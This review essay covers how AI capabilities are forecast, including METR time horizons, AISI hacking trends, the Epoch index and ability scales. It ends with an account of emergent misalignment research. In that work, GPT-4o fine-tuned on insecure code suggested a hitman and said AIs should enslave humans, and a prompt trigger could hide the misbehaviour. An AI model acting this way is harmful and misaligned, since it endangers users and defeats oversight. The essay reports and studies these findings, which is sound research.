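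Details of the test mattered too. The team compared the 2024 results with another project's, which had used several of the same training collections and ten of the same tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's scores showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

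Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share biases and that better measurement methods may overcome the difficulties. They advise developers to check that a scaling law holds for a task in their own setting before relying on it.

### Forecasts from richer measurements

Two papers from 2026 claim better forecasts, and both replace the average loss with more detailed measurements. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho, train a neural network to make the forecasts instead of looking for a formula that suits every task. The network receives a model's test scores from early in its training, the amount of computation used between those tests, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 pieces of validation text. It predicts later scores, with a range of uncertainty. The team trained it on 144 training runs of models with 90 million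 to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks.

They evaluated the network on runs that were not in its training data, including runs of models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Given the first 20 per cent of a run, it predicted the scores in the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the team supplied the true later losses, which a real forecaster would not know. The network's ranges were also reasonably well calibrated, as those meant to contain 80 per cent of the results contained 77.6 per cent.

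The improvement varied widely between tasks. On HellaSwag, the error was 6.6 points when always guessing the average score from the training runs, 4.0 with the S-shaped curve and 0.5 with the network. On MMLU, the three errors were 3.9, 3.6 and 2.0 points. Guessing the average was already fairly accurate there, so a small error is less impressive. On BoolQ, the network's error was still 5.3 points.

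About nine-tenths of the improvement over the S-shaped curves came from using a flexible predictor with access to earlier test scores, and about a tenth came from the detailed probabilities. The method therefore depends heavily on scores from earlier in the same run. It can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, and it correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent for the curves. It cannot give a forecast before training starts, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks. It also doesn't explain why scores rise, although they hope that researchers can study the network to find better formulas.

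Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress in models that cannot yet solve a problem. They give a model a solution written by an "expert", in practice another language model, and record its probabilities for each next token. A model that would never produce the solution alone may still assign a high probability to the crucial step when given the earlier ones. From these probabilities the team calculates 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices, with extra weight on certain kinds of token. The team did not remove expert solutions that reached a wrong answer.

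They first used the measures to rank 18 finished models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four of the tests and some of the models to learn how to combine the measures, then predicted the ranking on the other two tests. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36.

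In a second experiment, the team used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training collections would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model. A single measure put more than 85 per cent of pairs of collections in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's computing power. Developers could make this comparison before starting the large run, but it only ranks the collections and doesn't predict the larger model's score.

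The team forecast actual scores for one model, OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of its training and predicted its results on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. But the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable on the others, though it did much worse on two of them. On ARC Easy it missed by 4.9 points while the forecast from loss missed by 0.1, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from computing power was almost exact.

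For the difficult reasoning tests, where a sudden jump would matter more, the team showed that their measures follow smooth curves during training. They did not forecast the test scores, so they have not yet shown that a developer could use the method to predict when a model will start solving problems it currently fails.

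## Forecasts of the 2026 models and how they turned out

OpenAI and the Marin team forecast a model's results from a series of smaller models with the same recipe. For most public forecasts of AI progress, the forecaster ignores the recipe, plots the best models' results against their release dates, and extends a line through the points into next year. The 2026 models are a good test of this method because, before they came out, several institutes had published such lines and a few people had written down their expectations.

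### Measuring models by the length of a task

The best-known line belongs to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the "time horizon", which expresses the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The curve can be written as

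p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^k)

where H is the 50 per cent time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 16 hours and k is 1. The model then completes half of the 16-hour tasks, 80 per cent of the 4-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the 64-hour tasks. H doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

The horizon is also a weak predictor of whether a model will succeed at any particular task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

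If horizons double every d days, a horizon of H₀ grows to H₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave three values of d, each for a different span of years. The leading model on METR's list was then Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend by a year from there gives the following.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2026 |
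|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The forecasts differ by a factor of almost five only because their fits begin in different years. The choice of tasks also matters. METR had just enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models in both fits. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 per cent. METR attributes these changes in horizons mainly to the revised tasks and random noise in the runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. Few people had attempted the hardest tasks, so METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

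Uncertainty about the human times affects the horizons much more than it affects the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate, but it does change when models are forecast to reach a given length. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so even with the exact growth rate, a forecast could be wrong by three and a half months on the 89-day trend, or by nearly eight months on the 196-day trend.

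A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend since 2024 includes this easier range, since GPT-4o had a horizon of about six minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, had one of an hour. A forecaster might therefore have expected slower growth in 2026.

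### What forecasters expected of the horizon

Growth did not slow. Early in 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case the recent, faster rate continued. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40. A month later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, because METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. Even the 89-day trend gives less than ten hours for that date.

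Opus 4.5 alone is weak evidence of a faster trend, because METR's margin of error for it ran from just under three hours to just over twelve. But in May, METR added an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, already above the bottom of Cotra's range for December. METR also warned that it could not measure reliably beyond 16 hours with its existing tasks. Its chart could not show whether the best models of November had horizons of 19 hours or 92, so it could not settle which of the three trends was right.

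METR then built a harder test, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from a different measure, an index of general capability, to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate falls between the slowest and fastest trends.

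Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought this might produce a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

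Larger panels of experts have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. It is too early to score the institute's longer forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date of artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. The term here means AI that can outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

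### Hacking skills that outran the trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the same kind of measurement to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the growth it expected in a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

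Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would take almost two years to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. About eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but neither explains a gap this large.

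AISI had checked that its 4.7-month figure did not depend on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows how well a line describes past models, but it cannot detect a later change in the trend. AISI calls its curve "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

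Knowing where the new skill came from would help forecasters. If Anthropic trained Mythos Preview specifically to find and exploit security flaws, forecasters might learn little from the jump about other skills or about companies that do no such training. If hacking improved as a by-product of better programming and reasoning, they should expect other developers' models to improve at it too. Forecasters cannot tell from test scores which explanation is right, because a model gets the same score either way.

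A chart that plots each model once, at its release date, can also be misleading because it misses improvements between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview from different points in its development, and the later one was stronger. It completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and was the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower.

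### A smooth index made of uneven tests

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even more abrupt. In this test, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, models have to work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the best score by a model at the test's release in March 2026 as 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new flagship model had scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up for comparing models. In March, forecasters had only near-zero scores to base predictions on, as they had before earlier models suddenly gained new skills.

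Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed close to its trend. The research institute Epoch AI calculates the index by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, estimates that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so growth at that rate would give a score of 166 in September 2026. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra at 167. A later Epoch estimate, which uses data up to September 2026, gives growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

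The index can rise steadily while single scores jump because of how Epoch combines them. It assigns each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a, and chooses these numbers so that

score ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

matches the published results as closely as possible. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a steepness of 0.3. A model with an ability of 150 scores 5 per cent on it, and one with an ability of 167 scores 89 per cent. The rise from GPT-5 to Astra, at a pace close to the usual one, would therefore take this benchmark from near failure to near mastery in 13 months. A benchmark with a difficulty of 120 would hardly change, because both models would already score almost full marks.

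At any moment, scores on a few benchmarks are rising steeply, while the rest are too easy or too hard to change much. If the benchmarks' difficulties are well spread out, the combined score grows steadily as one benchmark after another goes through its steep rise. But to predict a particular benchmark's score from the index, a forecaster needs to know that benchmark's difficulty, which nobody can estimate well until some model starts to pass it. Until then, forecasters can't use the index to predict when models will gain a new skill, such as breaking into a network.

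The index and the time horizon show similar rates of progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. A gain of fifteen points a year would therefore mean one doubling every four months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for models since late 2024, excluding Mythos Preview. This agreement helps convert one measure into the other, but it doesn't explain why either grows as fast as it does.

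### A possible break in the trend at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported that this steady trend may have accelerated at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

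The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support the view that capabilities jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then improved at the same rate as before. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its competitors. That would explain how one company's index could accelerate while the best score across all companies stayed on trend.

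Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own doubts, including that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gives a wide range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow it down because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

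The acceleration surprised several people who follow these trends closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and Greenblatt had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Greenblatt had earlier taken seriously a possibility that proved too fast for 2025, but then expected less than METR found in 2026. The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was wrong in both directions. According to Naam, its chart showed that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months, whereas Todd's estimate is about one working week. But Mowshowitz says the speed-up of research is several months ahead of the scenario.

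Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on this dispute. The index should keep rising by about 15 points a year if the step at Mythos Preview was a single event, but it would rise by 30 if the rate had doubled across the industry. By the rule of thumb Naam cites, the 80 per cent horizon would grow eightfold in the first case and 64-fold in the second. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she also called for far more concrete evidence.

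### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores can be a poor guide to a model's usefulness at work. Naam compared the horizons implied by the index with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The index implied horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

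Part of this gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it hires are new to the problem, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field might finish up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Real tasks also tend to have less clearly defined goals than tests a program can mark. Naam also says that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extending METR's chart would suggest, so he does not expect the gap to close by itself.

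Results from other tests of messier work support his view of the present gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two had the highest scores on Epoch's index. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

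### Whether good extrapolation needs a theory

Someone who extrapolates trends can reasonably ask what a theory would add. A forecaster who extended a straight line through Epoch's data up to December 2025 could have come within about a point of Astra's score the following September. Reasoning about causes did worse than the trend in Greenblatt's example. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of about 100 minutes for August 2025, while the argument from reinforcement learning had suggested 480 minutes. GPT-5's measured horizon was 137 minutes. A forecaster may trust a plausible story about causes too much, whereas a trend already includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified.

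But this works only while those causes keep operating as before, and the curve cannot show when they will stop. METR prefers an exponential to an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But as with the S-curves for reinforcement learning, results from before a bend contain very little information about when it will come. The same is true of an upward break like the one in AISI's data. Forecasters also have to decide which years to fit, and to choose between 19 hours and 92, they need some view of what changed in 2024.

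*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2026, predicts that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reason is presumably that a company can increase reinforcement learning fiftyfold by raising its share from 1 to 50 per cent of a fixed budget, but after that it can at most double it without spending more. This is far from a theory, since it gives neither the new growth rate nor an exact date, but it does give forecasters a reason to watch reinforcement learning's share of computing budgets as well as the curve itself. METR's November results show no general slowdown on tasks that a program can check, so if the essay is right, the slowdown should come in 2027.

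## Predicting which questions a model will answer correctly

Trends in benchmark scores describe averages, which are little help to someone who wants to know whether a finished model will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 79.8 per cent on a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Anyone relying on that figure alone would have to give the easiest and hardest problems in the set the same chance of success, and would have no guide to whether the model could answer a question about tax law.

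A better forecast requires a description of the question as well as the model. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate questions by how much of each ability they demand, then measure models against the same ratings. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Putting questions and models on the same scales

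The team uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. Another rates how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The last rates how long a competent person would need to answer, because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, although it requires no more mathematical ability. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, and is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options.

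As a rule of thumb, each step up a level should cut the number of people who can answer by a factor of ten. About one person in 100 should be able to answer a level-3 question, and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. The team has not yet calibrated the scales against real populations, and one of its examples doesn't fit the rule well. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child taking the test must say where Sally will look for it. The team suggests this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds pass.

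OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. People who had not helped write the scales might have agreed less.

The team then tested 15 models, from the early Babbage-002, which got 10 per cent of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84 per cent. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they used only the questions that demanded no more on any other scale. They fitted a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level, much as METR does with task length. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the curve for natural science crosses 50 per cent at level 4.3.

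Unlike an average score, this measure of ability should not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama got 62 per cent of the natural-science selection right. If the team had repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's average would have dropped below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would have stayed the same.

Estimates of ability above 5 are less reliable. The test has few questions that hard, so Zhou and colleagues assume, without data, that success falls to zero by level 20, and they give that assumed point half the total weight in the fit. The estimates for the best models therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

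### From ratings to a probability

The profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model, R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3 per cent on the hard half of OlymMATH, although their creators describe both as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's ability is 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands 2 and 1 respectively on these scales, whereas the hard OlymMATH questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

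Suppose someone wants to ask this model an invented question. A tank is half full at noon, and two pipes are open. One would fill the empty tank in six hours, and the other would drain the full tank in ten. When will the tank be full? Together the pipes add a fifteenth of a tank each hour, so the answer is 7:30 p.m.

Suppose also that GPT-4o rates the question 3 for quantitative reasoning, 2 for logical reasoning and no higher than 2 for anything else. Quantitative reasoning is then the main demand, and the model's curve for that scale gives a rough estimate. The curve has the same form as Epoch's formula for benchmark scores, with the question's demand in place of the benchmark's difficulty. For a demand of 3, an ability of 4.5 and an assumed steepness of 1, the chance of a correct answer is

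p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 4.5)) = 0.82

If the question demanded level 5, the chance would be 38 per cent.

This estimate ignores every demand but one, and a model can fail a question that combines hard reasoning with obscure knowledge because of either. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a trained predictor that uses all 19 numbers. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to one model's past results. Each tree sorts questions by a series of thresholds. One tree might separate the questions with a quantitative demand of 3 or less, then those that are hard to guess, and so on until the tank question is in a group of 200 similar ones. If the model got 170 of those right, this tree's estimate is 85 per cent. If two other trees give 79 and 82 per cent, the forest's estimate is the average of the three, 82 per cent.

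### How accurate the predictions are

The team measured the predictor's accuracy in two ways. The first, AUROC, is how often the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect predictor. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. A predictor needs to do well on both, because one that always gave o1 an 84 per cent chance of success would have almost no calibration error on these questions but could not distinguish easy ones from hard ones.

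| Questions the predictor had to judge | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Tasks absent from its training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Benchmarks absent from its training data | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. For comparison, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict success directly from the text of each question. It matched the random forest on familiar tasks, but its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it did much worse than the forest on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop chip. The ratings seem to capture aspects of difficulty that carry over between subjects, whereas the language model relied more on clues specific to its training questions.

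An AUROC of 0.75 still means that the method puts one pair in four in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues also report that the drop on new benchmarks was largest, between 0.05 and 0.11, for models that reason at length before answering. So the method was least dependable for the more advanced kind of model on unfamiliar material, where a user would most want a forecast. The team thinks a wider range of questions, including harder ones, would close much of the gap, but has not shown this.

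Everyday questions are likely to be harder to predict than these. The team removed about 16 per cent of its questions because GPT-4o flagged them as ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, and later removed about 12 per cent of the rest because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether an answer was correct. Questions from real users are often vague, and many have no single right answer.

Better ratings won't eliminate all prediction errors. Zhou and colleagues point out that two phrasings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even when a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Many models also give different answers to the same question on different occasions. The effect of phrasing partly supports Worden's worry that a small change in the input can completely change a network's output. The predictor can estimate how likely a model is to answer a certain kind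 of question correctly, but it can't identify which phrasing will make the model fail.

The predictor also needs thousands of marked answers from the model itself, so developers cannot use it before they have trained the model. Researchers can reduce this testing but not avoid it. A selection of 6,179 questions gave nearly the same ability profiles as the full set, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets. The predictor covers only capability, not behaviour.

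### What people expect after seeing a model answer

Most people decide what to use a model for by trying a few questions and guessing how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They point out that a more capable model can perform worse in practice if people misjudge its limits.

Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who understands the first model gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. The same user sees the second model solve a multivariable problem and assumes it can do all mathematics. The user then gives it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. The second model gets a third of them wrong, although it can answer everything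 the first model can and more.

The researchers ran an online survey to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey did not name the models. Its questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench.

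In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers then trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 responses in total. People's revisions were regular enough for a program to predict them from the text of the questions.

Vafa and colleagues used this program to work out which questions people would trust various models with. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, the pattern reversed, and GPT-4 could do worse than less capable models on the questions people would choose for it. In that case, a careful person uses a model only when nearly certain that it will succeed, so the result depends on whether that certainty is justified. After a short interaction with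 the largest models, people were often nearly certain without good reason.

This was a simulation based on the survey, and nobody handed real work to GPT-4. Participants also saw only one answer before revising their estimate, whereas regular users see hundreds and may learn a model's weak points. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but its cause seems to extend beyond these models. People who can solve hard mathematical problems can nearly always do simple arithmetic, and it is natural to expect the same of a machine, but language models have solved hard problems and still gotten simple arithmetic wrong.

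Other studies found that people predict models poorly. In a review of this research, Zhou and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini's finding that people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. An earlier study by Zhou and others found that people's predictions became less reliable as models became more capable. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations from a model made people more confident in its answers, whether or not the answers were right.

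The random forest learned from thousands of a model's marked answers, while Vafa's participants saw one, so these results don't show that the forest has better judgement than people. None of these studies gave people and the forest the same questions and evidence. A fairer test would show people a model's ability profile and check whether their guesses improve. Zhou's team hopes they would, but has not tested this.

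### Whether an ability is a real quantity

A score can help predict a model's answers without measuring the ability it is named after. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and many AI benchmarks do badly by this standard. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but when Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of its questions, only the demand for finding relevant details in a text was both substantial and varied. By their criteria, none of the 20 benchmarks they examined measured all the abilities it claimed to measure and no others.

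Researchers have also tried to discover abilities from the scores themselves, using factor analysis to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Of two such studies carried out within months of each other, one found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and the other found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differ because the studies sampled different models.

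Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that these hidden factors are often little more than the size of the model. Larger models do better on almost every test, so a factor that seems to be general intelligence may just be the number of parameters. Similarly, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all rise with age among pupils aged six to sixteen, so factor analysis might find one "ability" behind all three that is really just age.

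Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect its test scores, with some allowance for errors in the tests. When he fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant factor that had stood in for size in earlier analyses disappeared. His model also predicted scores on tests left out of the fit better than a rival method based on scaling laws. This makes the abilities in his model more credible than the earlier factors, but different sets of hidden quantities can often fit the same scores about equally well.

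Zhou's team avoids part of the problem by defining its scales in words beforehand, so adding new models to the study cannot change what the scales mean. But that does not show that models have 18 separate abilities. Some demands usually occur together in the questions, and a predictor with only six of the 19 numbers lost just 0.01 to 0.03 of its accuracy on average. The team also reports fairly good predictions from just three numbers, none of which measures a mental ability in the ordinary sense: how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess.

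Different changes to a model affect different scores, which is better evidence that at least some of the abilities are distinct. Knowledge scores mostly rise with size, while models that reason at length do better on the scales for quantitative and logical reasoning, even when they are fairly small. If all the scales measured one underlying quantity, the scores should rise and fall together. However, the models being compared differ in many ways. A more direct test would be to train one model in a single ability and see whether it improves only on questions that demand it. Zhou and colleagues claim that the small DeepSeek model would still do almost as well on GSM8K if its quantitative ability fell from 4.5 to 3, but much worse if it fell to 1. They base this on the model's profile and did not alter the model to check.

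## An unforeseen effect of training a model on insecure code

A forecast of what a model can do does not predict how it will behave, and a little extra training can change its behaviour in ways its makers do not expect. The best-studied example became public in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for code and the answer supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one, the user wanted a function to copy a file, and the code also gave everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy.

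The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as the team had intended. But it also gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told someone who asked for its thoughts on AI that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

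GPT-4.1, a stronger model, gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did. A developer who had tried the data on a small model first would have seen almost no misalignment.

These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team chose the eight questions after seeing which ones drew interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 6 per cent. One of *Nature*'s referees put the rate for the other models at about 3 per cent or less (peer-review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). The team replied that it wanted to show the effect exists, not to measure it exactly, and that GPT-4.1's rate on the 48 questions was much higher than GPT-4o's.

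### What the controls ruled out

The team trained further models on altered versions of the data to find the cause. A model trained on secure code showed no similar effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Another control, a "jailbroken" model trained to comply with harmful requests, did comply with them but did not show the same hostility when answering innocent questions.

The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the request so that the user asked for code with a security flaw, for instance to teach a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. That intention seems bad when a programmer secretly gives a beginner unsafe code, but not when a teacher has asked for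 it.

In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the project, mentions an exception to this control that he calls "conditional misalignment". A model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt triggers it, so the teaching request may hide part of the effect instead of preventing it.

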